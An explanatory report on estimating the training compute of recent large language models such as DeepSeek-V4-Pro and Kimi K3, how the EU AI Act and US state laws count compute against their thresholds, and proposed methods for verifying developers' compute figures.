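Post-training could explain the rest. If OpenAI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens at 35% utilisation, that took about 740,000 hours and left 1.36 million for everything else. In that time, reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation would have used 2.4×10^23 FLOP, enough for about 6 trillion rollout tokens at 8N FLOP each. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 590 million rollouts, over 100 times as many as DeepSeek generated for R1-Zero. A mixture of the two explanations is more plausible. For example, 40 trillion tokens at 25% utilisation would take about 1.4 million hours and leave 700,000 for post-training.

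OpenAI's card says the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed "almost 10x fewer" GPU-hours than the larger one, although its 3.6 billion active parameters are only 29% fewer. The larger model therefore processed six to seven times as many tokens if both trained at the same utilisation, or had only about a sixth or a seventh of the smaller one's utilisation if they processed the same number. Thompson lists 13 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b, which implies a utilisation of around 35%, three times the figure for the larger model. The two models have similar designs, so such a large difference in utilisation would be surprising. OpenAI may instead have used much more compute for reinforcement learning on the larger model, then trained the smaller one partly on its outputs.

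An outsider can estimate total compute without choosing between these explanations. Assuming an average utilisation of 10–50% over all the hours gives 7.5×10^23 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. The token count is more uncertain, because an outsider also has to guess how much of that compute went into pretraining.

### DeepSeek-V4: close to 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller one, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, or 2.5×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total:

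6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below 10^25, and another trillion tokens would have brought it to the threshold.

With such a small gap, details that the 6ND rule normally ignores decide the result. The published dimensions allow a rough correction.

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 9.70×10^24 |
| Input embedding, which is a lookup | −0.18×10^24 |
| Module that predicts one further token | +0.36×10^24 |
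| Attention | +0.3×10^24 to +0.6×10^24 |
| **Total** | **1.02×10^25 to 1.05×10^25** |

The first correction assumes that DeepSeek's figure of 49 billion includes the embedding. The second accounts for a small module that learns to predict the token after the next one. If DeepSeek built it as in V3, the module has one extra layer and uses the output matrix a second time. Together these add the equivalent of about 1.8 billion active parameters.

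For attention, about half of V4-Pro's 61 layers compress every four earlier tokens into one entry, and the rest compress every 128. Every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens individually. Each entry that a token attends to takes about 262,000 FLOP per layer in the forward pass, since there are 128 heads and each is 512 numbers wide. With the backward pass, attention takes 1.9×10^10 FLOP per token for full 4,096-token passages, the length at which DeepSeek began training. Several short documents often share a passage, and tokens can't attend to other documents, so the actual figure at this length may be only half as much. Training on longer texts, up to a million tokens, raised the compute per token again. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it used at each length.

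V4-Pro's pretraining therefore probably took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, although the simplest formula gives slightly less. Rounding adds about 2.5% uncertainty, because "49 billion" could mean 48.5 billion and "33 trillion" could mean 32.5 trillion. With those lower values, the corrected total would be 9.9×10^24 FLOP.

These figures leave out discarded steps and post-training. When the loss jumped suddenly, DeepSeek returned to a slightly earlier checkpoint, and it calls the extra compute negligible. Post-training matters more. If it took 10% as much compute as pretraining, the minimum DeepSeek gave for V3.2, it added about 10^24 FLOP, enough to put the total above 10^25 even at the lowest values.

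Benchmark scores would have been a poor basis for estimating V4-Pro's compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that V4.1-Flash's base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests. Yet V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released within five months of V4-Pro, took 4.3×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, less than half as much as V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3: exact parameters, unknown tokens

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, ten days before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that at launch the company gave the total size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but not the number of active parameters. This makes the model a useful test of how well outsiders can guess.

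Moonshot did say the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Taking the same proportion of all 2.8 trillion parameters gives 50 billion parameters used per token. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* allowed for parameters outside these experts and guessed 65 billion. The true figure was 104 billion, so any compute estimate based on the guess would have been 38% too low.

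The dimensions listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, explain the difference. Each of the 896 experts has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072, or 33 million parameters, and 92 of the 93 layers have such experts:

All 896 experts: 92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.7 trillion

The 16 in use: 92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion

The experts contain nearly all the parameters in the file, but less than half of those used for a given token. The other parameters used for that token are in attention, two further experts that process every token, and other shared parts. Anyone could count all these parameters once the weights were public. The configuration also shows the type of each attention layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text and 24 whose compute does. For short passages, attention therefore adds only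 a few per cent to the 6ND estimate.

The model card gives no token count, and neither do two summaries of Moonshot's 47-page report, Diogenes's *Kimi K3* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. With 104.2 billion active parameters, the compute estimate depends on the assumed number of tokens as follows.

| Assumed tokens | Reason for the assumption | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
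| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | 9.7×10^24 |
| 30.5 trillion | Listed for Kimi K2.6 | 1.9×10^25 |
| 33 trillion | Same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1×10^25 |
| 45 trillion | Same as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.8×10^25 |

The first figure comes from *Kimi K2* (2025) and the second from Thompson's table. K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion training tokens, only 3% more than Moonshot used for K2 a year earlier. It would be unusual for a company to triple a model's active parameters without also using more data, so K3 is very likely above 10^25 FLOP.

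Copying a token count from another company's model introduces another error, because tokenisers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and calculates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenisers it compares. A copied count could therefore be wrong by 20% even if the two companies used similar amounts of text.

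Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's doesn't help to determine how much compute Moonshot used to train K3, because it means only that K3's methods need less compute for the same improvement.

The number of sandboxes Moonshot created, given in the technical report, allows a rough estimate of the compute for reinforcement learning. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three reasoning-effort levels, then distilled them into K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which a model can run programs, for training and evaluation. If each served a single rollout of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the model generated 0.5 to 5 trillion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, this is 4×10^23 to 4×10^24 FLOP, or about 2–20% of the middle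 estimate for pretraining. The true figure could be lower, because some sandboxes were only for evaluation, or higher, because many tasks need no sandbox.

### Mistral Large 3: a chip count without a duration

Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. In its announcement, Mistral said it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, but didn't give the number of tokens or the length of the run.

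The 6ND rule gives 3.7×10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens and 1.1×10^25 FLOP for 45 trillion. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 41 trillion tokens, so the model's training compute was probably below 10^25 FLOP, though this is much less certain than for gpt-oss-120b.

The chip count allows a second estimate. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 3,000 of them perform 2.6×10^23 FLOP per day at full speed. If Mistral's run lasted 57 to 78 days, about as long as the DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B runs, and reached 30–50% utilisation, it used 4.4×10^24 to 1.0×10^25 FLOP.

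The two ranges nearly match, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on what other companies did. At 35% utilisation, Mistral's chips could have processed 15 trillion tokens in 41 days or 45 trillion in 123 days. Both durations are plausible, so the number of chips alone doesn't rule out either token count.

If Mistral published the length of the run, the compute estimate would still depend on utilisation. A 60-day run, for example, would mean 4.6×10^24 to 7.7×10^24 FLOP. A token count would reduce the uncertainty about pretraining compute to a few per cent, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the remaining uncertainty comes from attention and rounding.

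## What compute do the laws count, and what depends on the figure?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Even an exact count of the pretraining operations may not settle whether such a model is above the threshold, and therefore which rules apply, because some other operations also count. The Act's figure includes some compute that leaves no trace in the weights, such as generating private synthetic data, but omits other compute, such as training a teacher model.

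### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

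The provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU, then has to notify the Commission. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, gives the deadline in Article 52 as two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may also classify the model on its own initiative.

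In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts, since they reserve chips long before a large run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. It must report the compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training could take the total over it.

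A provider can contest the classification in its notification. It might argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, and support this with benchmark scores, the parameter count or the amount of training data. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider has a better case if its model is just above the threshold than if it is at ten times that level. Safeguards the provider has added are not a valid reason, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and not as evidence that there is none. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

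### What changes for an open-weight model

Developers of free and open-source models normally don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemptions, a model needs both published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission excludes, for example, licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

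A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

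For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose corrected pretraining estimate is 1.02–1.05×10^25 FLOP, a difference of a few per cent could decide whether all of this applies.

### The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP

The Act defines general-purpose models by what they can do and sets no minimum compute. The Commission's guidelines add a simpler test, which generally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the earlier draft set the figure at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the draft figure was based partly on unrepresentative small models that academic and non-profit groups had trained for research.

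There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if training it took less than 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the 6ND rule, that corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. A small model's parameter count alone doesn't show which side of the threshold it is on. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. In another, training a model with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3×10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

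The two thresholds also apply to different quantities. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It uses the broader cumulative figure to decide whether a model has systemic risk. Generating private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold but not the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

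Many companies build on weights that another developer has published. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's outputs, the training took 7.7×10^20 FLOP, or about 0.02% of Qwen's pretraining compute.

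A company that does exceed a third only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

To apply this rule, the modifier needs to know the original model's compute. If the developer hasn't disclosed it and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

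The second limit can be far stricter than the normal rule. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 6.5×10^24 FLOP, but never publishes the token count.

| | Limit (FLOP) | Further training allowed before the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute known | 2.2×10^24 | 12 trillion tokens |
| Original compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | 185 billion tokens |

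Because the original developer disclosed so little, a company that builds on the model could become a provider after 1/65 of the training that would otherwise be needed. It can avoid this by estimating the original model's training compute itself, but the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Without a token count, an outside estimate of a large model's pretraining compute is typically accurate only to within a factor of about two.

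The one-third rule can also give different results for the same training, depending on who does it. If a developer pretrains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds 2×10^24 of further training, the total is 1.1×10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If another company does the further training, the model's total is the same, but the modification took only 22% of the original compute, so by the Commission's criterion that company is not the provider of a new model. The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission could still intervene.

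### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes cumulative compute only in general terms, as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission gives a list in an annex to its guidelines.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters in any stage of training | Yes |
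| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the model starts from or incorporates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
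| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. In May 2026, the Commission's publication page still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines.

The list excludes most development compute. Experiments that contribute only "lessons learnt by humans" don't count, which would remove nearly all of Olmo 3's development compute. Discarded text is harder to classify, because samples a developer rejects while building a dataset count, but not if it abandons the whole experiment and discards everything. The list also doesn't cover a training run that the developer rewinds to an earlier checkpoint after a sudden rise in the loss. The discarded steps updated parameters, but not those of the released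 model.

Distillation raises larger questions, because the Commission excludes the teacher's training but doesn't address the forward passes in which a teacher supplies probabilities for the student to match. Its general rule, that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, suggests that these passes count. Including them could decide how Llama 4 Maverick is classified, because its teacher's passes may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. But the teacher, Behemoth, needed many of those passes for its own training, which the Commission excludes.

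A similar problem affects reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. If those specialists are teachers in the Commission's sense, their training doesn't count, even though a developer that applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the final model would have to count it. The Commission could reject this literal reading of the list on the grounds that the specialists' training was meant to improve the released model.

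The compute count also depends on the choice of algorithm. A developer that uses PPO can leave out the compute for training the algorithm's second network, which predicts reward. The Commission doesn't specifically exclude the compute for running a finished reward model to score answers.

### How providers may estimate the figure

Providers can use either the chip-time method or a count of operations. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. A provider that uses the chip-time method may subtract calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

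The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04×10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be on either side of the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, but the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself.

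The Commission recommends the 6ND rule for counting operations in some large dense models, provided that attention adds little. Its test for this condition appears to contain a mistake. It calls a model large if the number of parameters is much greater than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites for the rule, compare a twelfth of the text length with the model's width instead. For Llama 3 8B and texts of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth of the length is about 10,900, which is far below the 8 billion parameters but well above the model's width of 4,096. The model would therefore pass the Commission's test, even though attention at that length can take more than four times as much compute as the 6ND rule counts.

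### A model just below the threshold

Consider a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters and 32 trillion pretraining tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that much of the training text is synthetic and that generating it took 4×10^24 FLOP. A generator with 100 billion active parameters would use that much, for example, to read 10 trillion tokens of web text and write 10 trillion tokens of new versions. Suppose the developer might also apply reinforcement learning with 2.5 trillion rollout tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP at 8N per token. The cumulative total then depends on whether the synthetic data is public.

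| Synthetic data | Without reinforcement learning (FLOP) | With reinforcement learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 9.6×10^24 | 1.06×10^25 |
| Private | 1.36×10^25 | 1.46×10^25 |

Only the model with public data and no reinforcement learning stays below 10^25 FLOP. If reinforcement learning takes less than 4×10^23 FLOP, whether the developer has to notify the Commission depends on whether the data is public.

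The weights can't reveal that status. Suppose one developer generates the text and keeps it private, while a second downloads an identical dataset from a public website. If both run the same training program with the same random seed and no reinforcement learning, their weights will match, apart from rounding differences. The first developer's cumulative compute is 1.36×10^25 FLOP and the second's is 9.6×10^24 FLOP. Even an outsider who recovered every training token from the weights couldn't tell which figure applied.

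The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason is practical for someone who collects web pages, but the exclusion oddly means that the developer who generated the data might reduce its own total by 4×10^24 FLOP just by publishing the dataset. The guidelines don't specify when the data has to become public for the exclusion to apply.

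### The dispute over 10^25

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was meant to identify the most advanced models. In an early explanation of the rules, the European Commission said that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. Many more models have since passed the threshold, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30, many of them from its own compute estimates.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold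 in the coming months, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. The amended text keeps the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 empowers the European Commission to change that figure without new primary legislation, through a type of secondary legislation called a delegated act. The Commission says it must do this when technological developments make it necessary.

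Some of those developments favour a higher threshold and others a lower one. Training budgets have grown, so a model at 10^25 FLOP is further behind the largest models than it was in 2023. This favours raising the threshold if its purpose is to single out the most advanced models, which the Act uses as the benchmark for high-impact capabilities. But training methods have also improved. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 5×10^22 three years later. The threshold would therefore have to be lowered if the rules were meant to cover every model with a fixed level of dangerous capability.

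Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and better data, fine-tuning, tools or longer reasoning during use can improve a model with little extra training compute. A fixed number will therefore miss some risky models and include harmless ones. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of models released, and a risk index in which compute is only one component.

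DeepSeek's recent models support part of this objection. The base models of V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash performed about equally well in the company's own tests. Yet the presumption probably covers V4-Pro, while V4.1-Flash is well below the threshold on pretraining compute alone.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and shouldn't determine which safeguards a developer needs. They propose it as a first filter to find models that regulators should examine more closely through notification, evaluations and risk assessments. For that purpose, compute has several advantages over capability tests: it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and a compute threshold spares companies that can't afford large runs.

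They also argue that outsiders can verify compute. Verification requires access to records of the developer's chips or training runs. The Act partly follows their approach, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But the stricter duties apply while a provider contests its classification, so the threshold does more than select models for a closer look. Deciding cases individually also takes more work as more models exceed the threshold.

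### California and New York

Two US states use a threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Unlike the EU's recital, the definition does not explicitly mention synthetic data generation. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

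New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That version included a cost test and a separate rule for models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue limit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

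The parameter count is more informative at the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3's pretraining would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, three and a half times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, is also well below the threshold. An outsider can be fairly confident that both models' pretraining took less than 10^26 FLOP. Only a very large amount of reinforcement learning or other later training would put Kimi K3 over the threshold.

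## How could a developer's compute figure be checked?

Compute thresholds depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. The public can check these figures only against what else the developer has published. The European Commission can demand the underlying records, but those could be incomplete, and researchers haven't yet shown how to prove that the records are complete for the largest models.

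### The public summary of training data

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to report the size of each type of data. For text, they choose one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

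Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would both belong in the top box, and so, very probably, would Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so the top box would imply at least 6.2×10^24 FLOP for one pass over the data, which isn't enough to show whether the model is above 10^25 FLOP. The top box can show that only for models with more than about 167 billion active parameters.

The middle box at least has an upper limit. A smaller model that makes one pass over 10 trillion tokens stays below 10^25 FLOP in pretraining. But the template records the size of the data, which doesn't show how many times the model was trained on it. The developer of the Commission's "Model G" would tick the middle box for its 61 billion tokens of data, although it processed 10 trillion tokens.

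In January 2025, the European Commission's AI Office (2025) presented slides on an earlier draft of the template, which had a field for the number of tokens or bytes. The slides also include the principle "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The final template has ranges instead of the number field. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes the level of detail as the result of balancing disclosure against trade secrets.

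### What the Commission can demand

Providers also have to keep technical documentation that the public never sees. As adopted in 2024, Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the number of data points, the training time and the computational resources used, for example in FLOP. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk. An open-source developer that estimates 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, therefore doesn't have to keep this documentation, even though a small error in its estimate would change its legal duties.

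Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask such a developer for information, demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit that uses these powers has 36 people. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company is based, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

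An official checking a compute figure would find documents more useful than access to the model, because an official with the weights faces the same limits as anyone who downloads them. With the training logs and the cluster's records, the official could calculate the compute once from the operations and once from the chip time, and see whether the two results agree.

No harmonised EU standard covers how to keep such records. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

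### Re-running samples of a training run

Logs come from the developer, so a verifier also needs a way to test whether they are genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and it wouldn't produce the same weights, because chips introduce tiny rounding differences that grow as training continues.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier for 200 epochs on 50,000 pictures, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. The second model ended up about 95% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. When they repeated single steps, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance.

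Their method therefore checks a run in pieces. The developer saves checkpoints and records the batches and settings used between them. If the data is private, the developer also publishes hashes of it, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the record is wrong.

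Jia and colleagues check the largest weight updates first, because someone who joins two unrelated runs to fake a longer one leaves a single large jump in the weights. With a checkpoint at every step, checking the largest update of each epoch took 1/390 of the training compute and was enough to catch such a jump. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of catching it. For a model that starts from existing weights, they also ask for a proof of how those weights were produced. A chain of such proofs would let an outsider add up the compute spent on earlier models.

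But Jia and colleagues designed the method for disputes over who owns a model, where a dishonest party claims to have done more training than it did. A developer near a legal threshold has a motive to claim less.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the stricter goal of showing which data produced the weights, even if the developer is willing to use more compute for a forgery than for the original run. The developer calculates a random seed from hashes of the entire dataset, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset changes the whole order, so the developer can't invent a dataset afterwards that fits the finished model.

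Their second test uses a short-lived form of memorisation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, but this advantage fades. The verifier measures the loss on 1% of the data at nearby checkpoints and checks whether it improves just after the model reportedly trained on that data. Together these tests use about 1.3% of the training compute, not including any segments the verifier re-runs. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is 1.3×10^23 FLOP, or roughly 90,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

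Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published Pythia checkpoints with up to a billion parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, the tests detected joined runs, invented checkpoints and segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the claimed data.

Added data is harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden text. Re-running the affected segment revealed it, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. If a tenth of the segments contain hidden data, 44 random checks have a 99% probability of finding at least one of them. If one segment in a thousand does, the probability is about 4%.

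This weakness matters more when searching for a few harmful documents than when checking compute. To hide a large share of a run's compute, a developer would have to add data to many segments, which random checks are likely to find, or add a lot of data to a few, which makes the weights change suspiciously far between checkpoints.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes the training text during the run and nobody can fix its order in advance. It also requires the developer to hand over its data, code and weights, which for most companies is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

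### Newer proofs

More recent systems record the run as it happens. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, in a signed chain that breaks if anyone edits an earlier entry. The software also repeats a random 1% of updates during the run. For a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. In tests, it almost always caught text that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to poison a model. In practice, the system's security depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the scrambled program that signs the chain.

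Because the chain has one entry per update, it would also give the number of training steps, which published weights lack.

Zero-knowledge proofs could solve the secrecy problem, because they convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update followed the declared procedure from proofs that the finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor. The second kind takes less computation. Because it covers only the finished model, the work required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the proof gives no information about training compute.

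Proving every step of a large run is still impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model. They propose that the developer commit to its data, architecture and starting weights before the run and publish hashes of intermediate results during it, while devices on the network cables record traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick random steps for the developer to prove.

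Each proof would also update a running count of FLOP and confirm that the count is below a declared maximum. A developer could then prove that a run stayed under 10^25 FLOP without revealing the architecture or the dataset.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, mostly to make the chips' rounding repeatable. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which excludes gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 3.

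### Why it is hard to show that nothing else happened

Even a perfect proof covers only the run it describes. A developer could prove that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP, even though generating private synthetic data for it pushed the cumulative total that the AI Act counts over that level. A proof of the final run would also leave out separate specialist models whose outputs the developer used as training data.

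To rule out unreported compute, a verifier has to examine how the developer's chips were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach called compute accounting, in which the developer shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a hidden run. Suppose the declared activities add up to 8×10^24 FLOP and the verifier wants to rule out another 2×10^24. An H100 running at full 16-bit speed would need about 560,000 hours to do that much computation, so a developer with 3,000 H100s would have to keep the unexplained time across all of them under eight days.

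This works only if the verifier knows about every chip, including rented ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore combines re-running segments with tracking chips through the supply chain. Software on the chips would also occasionally save snapshots of the weights held in memory. The developer would later have to supply a training record that explains each snapshot, and an undeclared run would leave snapshots with no matching record.

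### Records from data centres

A datacentre's power use is evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's chips or staff. In large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Hiding a run was possible, but in small-scale training it roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed.

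A power record could show how long a training run lasted. The number of chips used for Mistral Large 3 is public but the duration isn't, so a power record would leave utilisation as the main unknown in the chip-time method. It can't give the number of parameters or tokens, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

Distinguishing training from ordinary use is not enough for the AI Act, though, because developers also run models to generate synthetic data and rollouts, and on a power meter this may look like serving customers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* has a similar limit for this purpose, since it proposes a way to verify that a data centre isn't training a frontier model while leaving the operator free to run existing ones.

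Network records could cover both. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes devices that record traffic between servers and give the verifier only hashes of it. The verifier could later ask the operator to submit random samples of the full records to a secure room, where isolated computers would repeat the work. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is a working draft intended for agreements between rival states. Its guards and physical inspections seem excessive for a company contesting a 5% difference in FLOP.

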